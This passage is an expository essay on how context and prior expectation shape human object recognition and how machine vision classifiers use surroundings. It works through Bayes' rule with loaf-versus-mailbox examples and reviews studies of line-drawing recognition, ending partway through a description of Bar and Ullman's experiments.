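# Context in human image recognition, and whether machine vision should model it

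## Context, prior expectation and feature-based recognition

Visual object recognition is the ability to tell what a thing is by looking at it. A chair casts a very different image on the eye when the viewer moves, the lamp goes off or somebody hangs a coat over its back, and two dogs of different breeds may have little outline in common. People still name most of the things around them in a fraction of a second. They rely partly on the image of the object and partly on its surroundings and what they expect to find there. Researchers disagree about how much surroundings and expectations contribute.

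A flat ellipse with a short line across its middle could be many things when it appears alone on a white page. With a hat drawn above it, it looks like a half-closed eye. On a plate it looks like a bread roll with a slit in the crust, and in a row of Greek letters it looks like a theta. The ellipse and line are identical each time, so the change in interpretation must come from context, which is information other than the object's own image that bears on what the object is.

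What counts as context depends on what the viewer wants to name. When somebody is naming the ellipse in a drawn figure, the figure's hat is context, but when they are naming the whole figure, the hat is part of what they are naming. The "objects" in Bar and Ullman's experiments (*Spatial context in recognition*, 1996) were parts of simply drawn figures, such as a hat, a hand or an envelope.

Other definitions are looser. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* (Willems and Peelen, 2021) starts from dictionary definitions, in which context is roughly the situation that surrounds a thing and helps to explain it. *An Empirical Study of Context in Object Detection* (Divvala, Hoiem and colleagues) complains that computer vision researchers constantly use the word without clearly defining it, and lists ten sources of context. One of them, "local pixel context", includes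 the object's own boundary and shape. That is too broad here, because if an object's outline counts as its context, we cannot ask whether a person or a program recognised the object without context.

### Kinds of context

Neighbouring objects are the most familiar kind of context. Oliva and Torralba, in *The role of context in object recognition*, point out that they are informative in several ways. Some objects appear together, such as a table and a chair, and others hardly ever do, such as an elephant and a bed. Position also matters, since a keyboard is normally below a monitor, and so does orientation, since chairs face the table. These regularities differ in strength. A fire hydrant is almost always on the pavement, whereas a plate may be on a table, on a shelf or hanging on a wall, so the pavement is more useful for recognising the hydrant than the table is for recognising the plate.

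A viewer can also take in a scene as a whole, without identifying the objects in it. In a blurred street scene from Oliva and Torralba, observers report a car and a pedestrian, although the two are the same blob, with one rotated ninety degrees. Observers see the upright blob as a person because cars on a street are horizontal. In a similar example from Willems and Peelen, people see a distant speck as a boat when it is on a lake and as a car when it is on a road. Programs can capture this kind of context with little computation. They can sort scenes into broad types like city, nature or indoors without identifying any objects, using simple statistics such as how many edges run in each direction in each region of a photograph.

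Where and when a photograph was taken can help identify an object in it, even when nothing in the picture shows the place or time. A moose, for example, is more likely in a forest than in a kitchen. Divvala and colleagues' list of contextual information includes the photograph's coordinates, the terrain type, elevation, population density, season, recent rain, and the video frames just before and after.

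A viewer's task also affects what they look for in an image. Wardle and Baker (2020), in *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, separate task from visual context because an experimenter can change the task without changing the picture, for instance by asking people to judge an object's size on some trials and its colour on others.

Finally, words can act as context even when an image has no surroundings. The clearest examples are droodles, minimal drawings that make no sense without a caption. Bower, Karlin and Dueck (1975), in *Comprehension and memory for pictures*, showed people droodles with or without an interpretation and measured how well they later remembered the drawings. The study is a good illustration of words as context, but because it tested memory, it is only indirect evidence about recognition.

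### Prior expectation and ambiguity

Context is easy to confuse with prior expectation. A prior expectation, or prior, is how probable a viewer or program considers each interpretation before taking the object's own image into account. Context is something outside the object, such as a hat, a road or a caption, that changes the prior. For example, a plate makes "bread roll" more probable and "theta" less probable before anyone has inspected the ellipse on it. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the correct way to combine the prior with the evidence in the image.

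Viewers have priors even without context. Seriès and Seitz (2013), in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, call the lasting ones structural expectations. In their example, some shaded discs on a page look like bumps and one looks like a dimple, because viewers assume that light comes from above. Turning the page upside down makes the bumps look like dimples and the dimple look like a bump. Contextual expectations are shorter-lived. A drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit is more likely to look like a duck to someone who has just seen a flock of ducks, and more likely to look like a rabbit at Easter than in October. The distinction is not sharp. A visitor to Britain learns to expect traffic on the left while there, which is a contextual expectation, but after thousands of crossings they may keep expecting it at home.

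The same context can also produce different priors in different people. A row of Greek letters does not help someone interpret the ellipse if they have never seen the Greek alphabet. *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025) describes context as drawing on both current surroundings and accumulated knowledge. It is clearer to call only the surroundings context, and to treat the knowledge as what lets a viewer form a prior from them.

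A prior matters most when the image is ambiguous. Bar and Ullman essentially defined an ambiguous drawing as one that has several plausible interpretations, or no clear one, when shown alone. To apply this definition, they asked ten people to name each drawing in isolation before the main experiment. Drawings that everyone interpreted the same way became "key objects". One of the ambiguous drawings, a glass of beer, drew answers such as "ice cream" and "someone crying". Ambiguity in this sense depends on the viewers as well as the drawing, so a different group might well sort some of the drawings differently.

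A theory of recognition must also explain how people recognise unambiguous drawings. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, aimed to explain primal access, his term for the first contact between memory and the image of an isolated, unexpected object. In his theory, the visual system finds edges, divides the object where its outline turns sharply inward, and matches each part to one of at most 36 simple solids, such as blocks, cylinders and cones. The arrangement of the parts then identifies the object. For example, an arc on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc across the top makes a pail. This process uses no information from outside the object. But Biederman wrote that when the view is poor, the object's position in the scene or a label may supply some or all of the information, as when someone recognises a particular shirt in a laundry pile from a scrap of fabric.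 He treated such recognition as indirect, an inference over a short list of possible objects.

### How machines recognise objects by features

Biederman's theory explains recognition by features, and most machine recognition has also used some kind of feature. A feature-based classifier assigns a label by measuring patterns in the image, which are either designed by people or learned by the program. These classifiers differ in how much of the image can affect the label.

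Template matching is the simplest method. A programmer stores a small picture of each letter, and the computer lays it over the image at one position after another, scores how well the light and dark dots match, and picks the letter with the best score. The label depends only on the dots under the template, so an ellipse with a line through it gets the same score with or without a hat above it. The score drops if the letter is tilted a little or printed in another typeface.

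Hand-designed features made recognition less brittle. Engineers chose measurements that stay much the same when the image changes slightly, such as the number of edges running in each direction within each small square of the image. A statistical procedure then learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each measurement. To find objects in a photograph, the program slid a rectangular window over every position and scale and classified the contents as target or background, which Oliva and Torralba described in 2007 as the most common approach. The label depends on everything in the window, which may include more than the object. Divvala and colleagues mention a classic trick for improving such detectors by enlarging the window to include some of the surrounding pixels. A pedestrian detector with a larger window can therefore use the pavement under the pedestrian's feet.

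Some programs of the same period tallied features over the entire photograph instead of within a window. They reported whether the photograph contained, say, a boat, without locating it. Their labels could therefore depend on every part of the picture, including the water.

Convolutional networks learn their features from labelled photographs. A designer chooses the number of layers and the size of the filters, and training sets the values inside the filters. Each filter is a small template that the network slides over the image, and its output is high wherever the local pattern matches. Each later layer applies filters to the previous layer's outputs, so a value in an early layer depends on a few neighbouring pixels, while a value in a late layer may depend on most of the picture. The network then combines these values into one score per label, so the label can depend on any pixel in the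 image. Wardle and Baker note that by 2020 such networks had matched human accuracy on ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs.

A vision transformer cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and at every layer updates each patch's list with information from the others. In the usual design, patches in opposite corners can affect each other from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network would need many layers to connect them. Here too, the label can depend on everything in the image.

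A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images together with text. Some of these models only match the two. The best-known, OpenAI's CLIP (2021), converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, and training brings the lists closer when a picture and a phrase belong together. To classify a picture with CLIP, the user writes candidate labels and takes the one whose numbers are closest to the picture's. The result depends on the whole image and the labels offered. Other vision-language models answer questions in words. Their answers can depend on the image, the wording of the question, the earlier conversation, and regularities in their training text. A user who types "this is from a bakery" gives the model context in the same sense that a caption gives it to a person.

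### Why "feature-based" does not mean "context-free"

A feature-based classifier can use context, even if it does not understand the situation as a person does. "Feature-based" means only that the program arrives at a label by measuring patterns. If it measures them over the whole photograph, it can use the background as well as the object's own shape and texture. It is context-free only if the patterns it measures are confined to the object.

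A classifier can learn to use context without being designed to. In ordinary training, each example is a photograph and a single word, and training adjusts the network's values to make the right word more probable. Nothing in the example marks which pixels belong to the object. If most photographs labelled "boat" also contain water, values that respond to water reduce the error much as values that respond to hulls do, and the finished network will probably contain some of each. The network learns people's habits in taking and choosing pictures in the same way. Divvala and colleagues call this cultural context, and one of their examples is photographers' tendency to centre the subject.

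A classifier's design and the crop of the picture determine whether it can use an object's surroundings, but researchers have to experiment to find out whether a trained classifier does use them. The natural test is to keep the object's pixels fixed, change everything else, and see whether the label changes.

A program can be context-free and still have a prior. If an engineer trains a network only on objects cut out along their outlines, the network has no background to use. But if 90% of the cut-outs are dogs, it will lean towards "dog" whenever an image is unclear. A person looking at a drawing on a blank sheet in a laboratory sees no surrounding scene, but still has the instructions, the earlier drawings and the knowledge of being in an experiment. Wardle and Baker think researchers have probably overrated the role of shape because they have long tested people with single objects on blank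 backgrounds.

Researchers disagree about how far people depend on context to recognize objects. In Biederman's theory, people recognize an object mainly by its parts and use the surroundings mostly when the view is poor. Willems and Peelen regard context as part of the brain's core processing, not an addition to it. The dispute is partly about whether context shapes the analysis of the image or only the choice among answers afterwards, and partly about how often everyday seeing resembles a clear view of one isolated object.

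The other question is whether engineers should build machines to do the same. Bar and Ullman argued in 1996 that knowledge of typical arrangements would narrow a program's search among its stored models of objects and help it with degraded or missing information. More than a decade later, Divvala and colleagues observed that nearly everyone in computer vision agreed that context was valuable, but that people who needed a system to perform well almost always went back to local windows. They blamed a lack of common tests and confusion over what "context" meant. Networks that process the whole picture now take in an object's surroundings by default. Engineers therefore have to decide which kinds of context a system should use, and whether to keep the contribution of context separate from the evidence in the object's own image so that people can check it.

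## How context and image evidence combine

A low box with a rounded top in a blurred photograph could be a loaf of bread or an American roadside mailbox. A viewer who knows that the photograph shows a kitchen will probably call it a loaf, and one who knows that it shows a street will probably call it a mailbox. Bayes' rule gives how much each setting should shift a viewer's judgment, so it also shows when a viewer has relied on the setting too much.

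### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule follows from how probabilities multiply. Among all the things a person might look at in a kitchen, the share that are loaves and produce this blurred image is the share that are loaves, times the share of loaves that produce the image:

P(loaf and image) = P(loaf) × P(image | loaf)

The vertical bar means "given". The same equation holds for mailboxes. Once the viewer has the image, only the things that could have produced it matter, so the viewer can compare loaf with mailbox by dividing one equation by the other:

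P(loaf | image) / P(mailbox | image) = [P(image | loaf) / P(image | mailbox)] × [P(loaf) / P(mailbox)]

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Odds of 20 to 1 for loaf mean that loaf is 20 times as probable as mailbox. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a loaf would produce such an image divided by the probability that a mailbox would.

Context is combined with image evidence by assuming that the two are independent given the object. A loaf, for example, is assumed to be equally likely to produce a particular image in a kitchen or on a street. Under this assumption, the kitchen changes only the prior odds that the object is a loaf, and the likelihood ratio depends only on the image, so a viewer or an engineer can estimate the two separately.

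Suppose the blurred shape slightly favours mailbox, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 for loaf over mailbox. Suppose also that loaves are 20 times as common as mailboxes in a kitchen, and mailboxes are 50 times as common as loaves on a street. A sharp picture of a mailbox, with its flag and hinged door visible, favours mailbox by 1,000 to 1.

| Setting and picture | Prior odds, loaf to mailbox | Likelihood ratio for loaf | Posterior odds, loaf to mailbox | Probability of loaf |
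|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, blurred | 20 to 1 | 0.8 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Street, blurred | 1 to 50 | 0.8 | 1 to 62.5 | 1.6% |
| Kitchen, sharp | 20 to 1 | 0.001 | 1 to 50 | 2% |

The first two rows use the same blurred image, and changing the setting alone reverses the answer. In the last row, the kitchen has almost no effect, and the probability of a mailbox is 98%. With more than two candidates, the viewer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each one, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

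The independence assumption is rarely exact. People photograph mailboxes from further away than loaves, for instance, so a mailbox on a street tends to look smaller and blurrier in photos than the same mailbox on a kitchen table. *Filling-In and Suppression of Visual Perception from Context* (Zhaoping and Jingling, 2008) describes a case in which context changes both the prior and the likelihood. People briefly saw a display and reported whether there was a faint vertical bar at its centre. When faint bars stood in line with that spot, people answered "yes" more often than when nothing surrounded it, even if the centre was empty. When the surrounding bars had high contrast, people answered "yes" less often. In the researchers' model, a row of bars raises the prior probability that another bar completes it, but viewers also expect the missing bar to be about as strong as its neighbours, so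 a faint trace between strong bars looks like noise.

### When context helps and when it hurts

Mailboxes sometimes turn up in kitchens, perhaps newly bought and not yet put up. A viewer who applies Bayes' rule correctly will still call one a loaf in a blurred photograph. If 1,700 kitchen objects all produce this blurred image, odds of 16 to 1 mean that 1,600 are loaves and 100 are mailboxes. A viewer who always answers "loaf" is right 1,600 times and misnames all 100 mailboxes. A viewer who ignores the kitchen and goes by the image alone always answers "mailbox" and is right 100 times.

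Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille (2004), in *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, make the same point about an "ideal observer", which makes the best possible use of prior and image. It performs best on average over all images but can be wrong about any one of them, so in that sense it may "see" illusions. Real people often do a little worse because they do not always pick the most probable answer. McClelland (2013), in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, notes that people and animals often choose each answer roughly in proportion to its probability. Someone who did this in the kitchen would say "loaf" 16 times out of 17 and be right 89% of the time instead of 94%.

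The best answer also depends on how much harm each error does. If calling a mailbox a loaf does 20 times as much harm as the opposite mistake, the expected harm of answering "loaf" is 20 × 1/17, or about 1.2, and the expected harm of answering "mailbox" is 16/17, or about 0.9. "Mailbox" is then the better answer, even though there is a 94% probability that the object is a loaf.

Prior odds can be useful even when they are inaccurate. With the blurred shape, "loaf" is the more probable answer whenever the prior odds exceed 1.25 to 1, so odds of 3 to 1 and 200 to 1 give the same answer with different confidence. With the sharp picture, the prior odds would have to exceed 1,000 to 1 for "loaf" to be the more probable answer. Context therefore changes answers most often when the image is ambiguous, and recognition programs also gain the most from it at low resolution.

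Context reduces accuracy when the prior is so inaccurate that it falls on the wrong side of that threshold. Suppose an experimenter edits loaves and mailboxes into kitchen photographs in equal numbers. The correct prior odds are then 1 to 1, and a viewer who answers "mailbox" to the blurred shape is right 56% of the time. A viewer who still uses 20 to 1 answers "loaf" and is right 44% of the time, which is worse than ignoring the kitchen. McClelland describes the same problem in reading experiments, where experimenters may choose words without regard to how common they are, while readers still favour common ones. If the connections between a reader's neurons embody those expectations, the reader may not be able to drop them during an experiment. Priors also go out of date. If a town removes its roadside mailboxes, the 1 to 50 odds become wrong there, and a blurred image won't reveal the change.

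Context can also be redundant. The image may have already settled the answer, as when a clearly photographed loaf sits on a kitchen table, or the context may carry the same information as the image. If someone looks at the blurred photograph, guesses, and writes "loaf" underneath, the caption adds no evidence beyond the blur and the writer's own expectations. A second viewer who treats the caption as independent evidence will be too confident.

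### How well people know what belongs where

The kitchen odds above are invented. Real viewers have to estimate such odds from experience. Greene (2016), in *Estimations of object frequency are frequently overestimated*, compared people's estimates with counts from photographs of 16 kinds of scene, at least 95 of each, in which trained labellers had named the object at every pixel. In one experiment, ten people listed the objects they would always, often, sometimes or never find in each scene. In two online experiments, 43 and 46 people used a slider from 0 (never) to 100 (always) to rate how often a named object appears in a named scene.

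People overestimated in every comparison. Their estimates were 11% too high with the lists. With the sliders they were about 30% too high, whether or not the instructions asked people to imagine a single photograph, and 45% to 50% too high against a second set of photographs. The average overestimate across all the experiments was 32%. People also made similar errors. The order in which two people listed the objects "always" present had an average correlation of 0.43, whereas random orderings never exceeded 0.08.

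Some of the excess may come from the photographs. Only 60% of the bathroom pictures contained a toilet, and surely a larger share of real bathrooms have one. Greene suggests that people's estimates reflect the continuous experience of moving around a room, which would make the estimates useful for finding things that are out of view.

The effect of these errors on recognition depends on their form. If people overestimate every object by the same factor, the factor cancels when they compare two objects, and the odds don't change. If they add the same number of percentage points to every object, rare objects gain the most proportionally. For example, if 40% of kitchens contain a loaf and 2% contain a mailbox, the odds are 20 to 1, but adding 32 points to each gives 72 to 34, or about 2 to 1. The blurred shape would still be identified as a loaf, but with a probability of 63% instead of 94%.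 Greene's averages do not show which form is closer to the errors people make. Even an exact count of the kitchens that contain a loaf gives only a rough prior for one shape on one table, because a kitchen may hold one loaf and thirty plates.

### Counting the same context twice

Engineers often assemble a recognition system from parts, which makes it easy to count the same context more than once. Suppose a network processes a whole kitchen photograph and has learned from its training how rare mailboxes are in kitchens. Its output for the blurred shape, 16 to 1 for loaf, already reflects that rarity. If an engineer who does not know this adds a later step that multiplies the output by the kitchen odds, the result is 320 to 1, or 99.7%. The system still identifies the shape as a loaf, but its confidence is too high.

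When the picture is moderately clear, counting the context twice can change the answer. Suppose the image favours mailbox over loaf by 100 to 1, and the kitchen favours loaf by 20 to 1. Counting the kitchen once leaves mailbox ahead by 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. Counting it twice puts loaf ahead by 4 to 1, so the system misidentifies the mailbox.

To avoid counting the kitchen twice, the engineer can give the network only the object's own pixels, so that only the later step uses the kitchen. Alternatively, the engineer can measure how much the background already affects the network's output by pasting the same object onto a kitchen, a street and a neutral background and comparing the output odds. If the kitchen background raises the odds for loaf by a factor of 5 and the correct factor is 20, the later step should multiply them by only 4.

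### The priors inside a trained classifier

McClelland shows where in a network the prior that a classifier learns from its training set can be stored. The network has one unit for each label. Each unit adds up a fixed number, called its bias, and one weighted input for each feature in the image. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each unit's total and divides by the sum over all units, so that the outputs add up to one. If each bias is the logarithm of the label's prior, and each weight is the logarithm of the probability of a feature given the label, the output is exactly the posterior, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities in Bayes' rule.

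Training a modern network on labelled examples pushes its output for an image towards the share of each label among the training examples that look like it. That share is a posterior, and its prior is the mixture of labels in the training set. In *Inferential Models of the Visual Cortical Hierarchy*, Kersten and Yuille (2014) call algorithms that model the posterior directly discriminative, and those that keep the likelihood and the prior separate generative. A generative algorithm can take a new prior directly, but a discriminative one needs its old prior removed first.

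Division removes the effect of the training odds. Suppose the training set of cut-out objects contained nine loaves for every mailbox. For the blurred shape, the classifier will give odds of 0.8 × 9, or 7.2 to 1, for loaf, which is a probability of 88%. Dividing by the training odds of 9 recovers the likelihood ratio of 0.8. Multiplying that by the street odds of 1 to 50 gives new odds of 0.016, so the probability of loaf falls below 2%. With many labels, the engineer multiplies each label's output by its new prior divided by its training prior, then rescales the results to add up to one, without retraining the classifier.

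This works only if the outputs are accurate probabilities. Suppose a network reports a 99% probability of loaf for a group of images, but only 90% of them are loaves. Its odds are 99 to 1 when they should be 9 to 1. Dividing by 9 gives 11 to 1 in favor of loaf, although the images favor neither loaf nor mailbox. The objects must also look the same in the new place as they did in training. And if the network trained on whole photographs, dividing by 9 removes the effect of the overall proportion of loaves but leaves any effect of the background. Multiplying by street odds would then count the influence of the street twice.

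### Morton's logogen model

Psychologists also developed a model that adds evidence from context and image. Morton (1969), in *Interaction of Information in Word Recognition*, proposed that the mind has a counter, which he called a logogen, for each word a person knows. When a word appears, its visual features add to the count of every word that has those features. An unfinished sentence adds to the counts of words that fit its meaning. The counter records only the total, not its sources, and when the total reaches a threshold the word becomes available as a response. If "raspberries" needs a count of ten and the sentence supplies four, the visual features need to supply only six.

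Counts from a glimpse fade within about a second, but a sentence can maintain the counts it contributes. Common words have permanently lower thresholds, which give them the same advantage as a helpful context. In Bayesian terms, the threshold acts as a lasting prior and the sentence as a temporary one.

Random fluctuations in the counts make the response a matter of probability. To calculate it, Morton gave each word a response strength, and assumed that the probability of a word is its strength divided by the total of all the strengths. Adding counts corresponds to multiplying strengths. If the glimpse multiplies the correct word's strength by α and leaves the others alone, then

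logit P(correct with both) = log α + logit P(correct from context alone)

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. This is Bayes' rule in odds form, with α as the likelihood ratio and the odds of guessing the word from its context as the prior odds. An experimenter can work out α by showing the word without a context.

Morton tested the equation on data from Tulving, Mandler and Baumal (1964), who had shown people 18 words for up to 140 milliseconds, after zero, two, four or eight words of a sentence. For "raspberries", the eight words were "We all like jam made from strawberries and". If glimpse and sentence contribute separately, a longer sentence should add the same amount to the log odds of a correct response at every exposure time, and the plotted results should form parallel lines. They did, except at the two longest exposures after eight words. The gap between the lines was 0.332,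 close to the predicted 0.325, but that agreement means little because, as Morton acknowledged, the estimate of how often people could guess a word from context alone rested on three correct guesses out of a possible 450.

Knowing the possible answers in advance is also a form of context. The model predicts that the odds of a correct answer are inversely proportional to the number of wrong alternatives. When Miller, Heise and Lichten (1951) played words in noise from known lists of 2 to 1,000, performance fell with list length at about 82% of the predicted rate on a logarithmic scale. Morton thought this was reasonably close and listed several reasons for a mismatch, such as listeners considering fewer words than were on the list.

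Rubenstein and Pollack (1963) gave people either an unfinished sentence or the first few letters of a word, then played the word in noise. After a sentence, making the word clearer improved the log odds of identifying it by about the same amount however predictable the word was. After letters, it improved the log odds less the more letters people had, because the letters and the sound are partly redundant. People also had to guess the word before hearing it. At the noisiest level, those who guessed wrongly then scored lower than the whole group had by guessing alone. Morton explains this by proposing that guessing a word lowers its threshold, so a wrong guess interferes with the right answer. The comparison exaggerates the interference, though, because the wrong guessers were all people whom the context had already failed to help.

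The model covers more than reading and listening. Stephen Palmer later fitted it to data on how people name drawings of objects after seeing a scene.

### Interactive activation

In the logogen model, context and a word's features both add to the word's count, but words do not affect how their letters are perceived. McClelland and Rumelhart (1981), in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, let letters and words influence each other to explain why people identify a briefly shown letter more accurately inside a word than on its own. Their computer model has units for visual features, for each letter in each of four positions, and for 1,179 four-letter words. Active features raise the activation of letters that contain them and lower the activation of letters that don't. Active letters do the same for words, words suppress one another, and an active word raises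 the activation of its own letters. Common words have a slightly higher resting activation.

In one simulation, the model is shown the word WORK with the first three letters clear and a last letter that could be K or R. At first the units for K and R rise together, while D falls because the visible features rule it out. The unit for "work" gets support from all four positions, and no word in the model's vocabulary fits the alternative, WORR. By about the fourth time step, "work" is active enough to feed back to K, which pulls ahead of R. "Word" rises briefly because it shares three letters, and then "work" suppresses it. K ends near 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, and R stays well below it because only its features support it.

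The same design could apply to objects in scenes. A stove and a tap would activate a unit for "kitchen", which would raise "loaf" above "mailbox" for the blurred shape. But "loaf" would also support "kitchen", and some of that support would return to "loaf", so the network would count the same evidence twice. McClelland recounts that the psychologist Dominic Massaro showed that the original model did not produce the parallel lines Morton had found, and that some researchers concluded that two-way influence must distort the probabilities.

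Feedback from words to letters need not count a letter's evidence twice. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had worked out a method in which the network records each letter's contribution to a word separately and divides it out before the word's support returns to that letter. In the example, the last position would then receive only the support due to W, O and R. This requires every unit to keep its upward and downward support separate, whereas the 1981 model passed a single activation value in both directions.

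A program can compute the correct probability of each part and still get the whole wrong if it chooses each part separately. In McClelland's example, so little of a three-letter word is visible that its letters could be H or F, then E or O, then W or X. The words that fit are FEW, FOX, HEX and HOW. If they are equally common, every word and every letter is equally probable, so a program that chooses each separately could settle on the word FEW and the letters H, O and X. A newer version of the model avoids this by picking a letter for each position at random, in proportion to its probability, then picking a word given those letters, then picking letters again given that word. Over many rounds, each combination of word and letters comes up in proportion to its probability. Similarly, if a blurred scene could be a kitchen with a loaf or a front yard with a mailbox, a program that chooses the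 scene and the object separately may report a kitchen with a mailbox.

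## Experiments with line drawings, alone and in context

If people combine context and image evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, context should matter most when an image fits several objects about equally well. Line drawings are useful for testing this because researchers can remove lines until a drawing becomes ambiguous, or put the same lines in different surroundings. People recognise ordinary drawings of familiar things with nothing around them, and they depend more on surroundings, captions and expectations as the drawing becomes more ambiguous. The evidence for this is incomplete, because the experiments used different drawings and tasks, and none made a drawing gradually more ambiguous while keeping the context the same.

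### Recognising drawings without context

Anecdotes about people who could not identify the objects in pictures once suggested that recognising pictures is a learned skill, like reading. Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, tested this on one boy. From his birth, his parents taught him the names of toys and other solid objects, never named a picture in front of him, and kept pictures out of his way as far as they could. He still saw some. A Japanese print hung in a room he often passed through, billboards lined the roads, his high chair had a picture of babies stuck to it, and six times he came across a picture book or saw the label on a jar of baby food.

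At 19 months, the boy began to look for pictures himself. He glimpsed a horse on a television in the next room and cried "dog", and he pointed at the picture on his high chair and said "baby". His parents could not have ignored this much longer, so the testing began.

Hochberg and Brooks used 21 cards showing familiar things such as a car, a shoe, a doll and a key, some as outline drawings and some as photographs. With one exception, the boy saw the outline drawing of an object before any photograph of it, so he could not use the photograph to work out the drawing. Two judges who had not been in the room listened to tapes of his answers. They had heard him name the real objects, so they knew his pronunciation, and they knew which eight names might come up, but not the order of the cards. From his answers alone, they identified the line drawings more often than expected by chance (p < 0.01).

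Some of the answers were hard to interpret. A word that sounded like "shoe" may have been "thank you", and the boy once said "Jody", his sister's name, because she had just come into the room. A toddler's small vocabulary may also have made the task easier. In Morton's model, a correct answer is more likely when there are fewer wrong alternatives, and a boy who has no word for "slipper" cannot call a shoe a slipper. Still, one child is enough to show that it is possible to recognise outline drawings without instruction.

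Later research mostly supports this. *Drawing as a versatile cognitive tool* (Fan, Bainbridge and colleagues) reviews studies in which five-month-old infants were sensitive to the match between line drawings and real objects, and adults from communities with no tradition of pictures recognised drawings of familiar things. *Probing the Neural Basis of Visual Abstraction* (Qudrat, Taghian Alamooti and colleagues, 2025) found that macaque monkeys recognised sketches about as well as artificial neural networks did. But experience clearly helps. Children of 15 months who learn a word from a picture are more likely to apply it to the real object if the picture is realistic, and between the ages of two and ten children become much better at telling what a drawing is meant to show.

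People in different cultures also draw in similar ways. For *The Edge Statistics of Drawings from Around the World*, researchers asked 30 adults in six places, from the Bora people of the Amazon to city dwellers in Japan, to draw 50 common things. They measured the length, orientation and symmetry of the lines. The patterns that distinguish broad classes, such as living and nonliving things, appeared in the drawings regardless of culture. A viewer who knows what animals and tools look like can therefore probably use much the same evidence to recognize them in a drawing from anywhere.

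Untrained adults usually don't draw well, so their sketches are a harder test of recognition than a psychologist's neat outlines. Eitz, Hays and Alexa (2012), in *How Do Humans Sketch Objects?*, collected 20,000 sketches by non-experts, spread evenly over 250 categories such as "teapot" and "car". Other people identified the correct category 73% of the time, where chance was 1 in 250. A program that used hand-designed features was right 56% of the time. R&D World's *Deep Neural Network Recognizes Hand-drawn Sketches More Accurately than Humans* (2015) reported that a neural network called Sketch-a-Net had reached 74.9%, slightly ahead of people at 73.1%.

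Some of the errors people made probably had more to do with the categories than the drawings. The collection has separate categories for "seagull", "pigeon", "flying bird" and "standing bird", and a sketch of a seagull in flight fits at least two of them. Somebody who calls it a flying bird has recognised most of what the drawing shows. A recognition rate of 73% is high for amateur sketches on a blank background, but some context would help with a sizeable minority of them.

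### Why a few lines are enough

It is not obvious why people can recognise line drawings. Real objects rarely have lines around them, and people have not been drawing long enough for their eyes to have evolved to suit drawings. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that pictures are symbols, which people learn to interpret as they learn an alphabet. On that view, it is hard to explain how the boy who had seen almost no pictures could recognise drawings, or how the infants and monkeys could.

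Sayim and Cavanagh (2011), in *What Line Drawings Reveal About the Visual Brain*, propose that line drawings work because of how nerve cells respond to edges. In the first areas of the brain's cortex to process input from the eyes, many cells respond to edges at a particular orientation and ignore uniform areas. These cells evolved to detect places where a light surface meets a dark one, but they also respond to thin dark lines. A drawn cube and a real cube therefore activate them in much the same pattern. On this account, artists discovered and exploited a lucky accident of the visual system.

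Sayim and Cavanagh themselves explain that this account is incomplete because shadows have edges too. If somebody traces every edge in a photograph, shadow borders look like object borders, and the result is usually impossible to interpret. In one of their examples, a face that people can recognise only by its pattern of light and shadow becomes unrecognisable when reduced to outlines. Artists leave out shadow borders, even prominent ones. The visual system must discard them as well, but nobody has found where in the brain this happens.

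Some of the lines artists keep are especially informative where they meet. When one object stands in front of another, the far object's outline stops at the near one and forms a T. Three lines meet in a Y at the front corner of a cube, and lines cross in an X where one surface is transparent. These junctions let a viewer work out the arrangement of surfaces without knowing what the object is or where it stands. This fits Biederman's view that people can recognise an isolated object from its parts.

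Hertzmann (2020), in *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, objects that an image made of edges is no more natural than a line drawing, so the edge account still has to explain why people see objects in it. He proposes that people see a line drawing as if it were a rough version of a realistic image with unusual materials and lighting. Suppose everything in a scene is painted matte white, and the only light comes from a lamp at the viewer's eye, like a headlight. The brightness of a point on a surface is then

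I = n · (c − p) / |c − p|

where p is the position of the point, c is the position of the eye, and n is an arrow of length one that points straight out of the surface. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the viewer. A surface that faces the viewer has brightness 1, and one that is just turning out of sight has brightness 0.

On a white ball some distance away, brightness falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the rim. It is still 0.5 at 87% of the way out and 0.14 at 99%, so the ball looks like a white disc with a thin dark border, which is how people draw a ball. Tracing the darkest curves in such an image with a black pen gives the outlines of every object in it. Adding the places where brightness dips without reaching zero also gives the folds in a sleeve or the creases around a mouth.

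Hertzmann cites a study by Cole and colleagues, who asked artists to make faithful drawings of three-dimensional models. Rule-based drawing programs predicted most of the lines the artists drew. Hertzmann also informally tested a program that estimates how far away each part of a photograph is. Its developers had trained it only on photographs and live-action film, yet it gave plausible distances for some line drawings, particularly of streets, though it often did badly on others. This suggests that the ability to interpret drawings can sometimes come from experience of ordinary images.

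Drawings of a cube are a problem for Hertzmann's account because headlight shading produces no thin dark line where two flat faces meet, yet people draw one there. He suggests that viewers may see the outer edges as slightly rounded corners and the inner ones as black marks on a white surface, or that they simply learn what such lines mean. He adds that earlier researchers do not seem to have tested untrained viewers on drawings of this sort. Hochberg and Brooks came close to such a test. After playing with a toy box made of stiff wire for a month, the boy they studied immediately identified one drawing of it as "box", though he was unsure about another. But the lines in those drawings matched actual wires, so the boy did not need to know that a line can stand for a corner.

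Fan and colleagues point out that an account based on edges also does not explain how people recognise amateur sketches with missing details and wildly wrong proportions. A realistic image of a badly drawn horse would show a deformed animal. According to Sayim and Cavanagh, when the lines roughly match a familiar pattern, memory supplies the rest. But some drawings have so few lines that they match several familiar patterns, and the viewer then needs some other way to choose.

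### Parts of cartoon figures

Bar and Ullman made such drawings from parts of eight cartoon figures. They paired an ambiguous part with a "key" part, which everybody in their pilot test had interpreted the same way. Of their 63 displays, 33 showed a single part, 15 showed a key part and an ambiguous part positioned as in the original figure, and 15 showed such a pair scrambled, with the parts placed randomly at about their original distance from each other.

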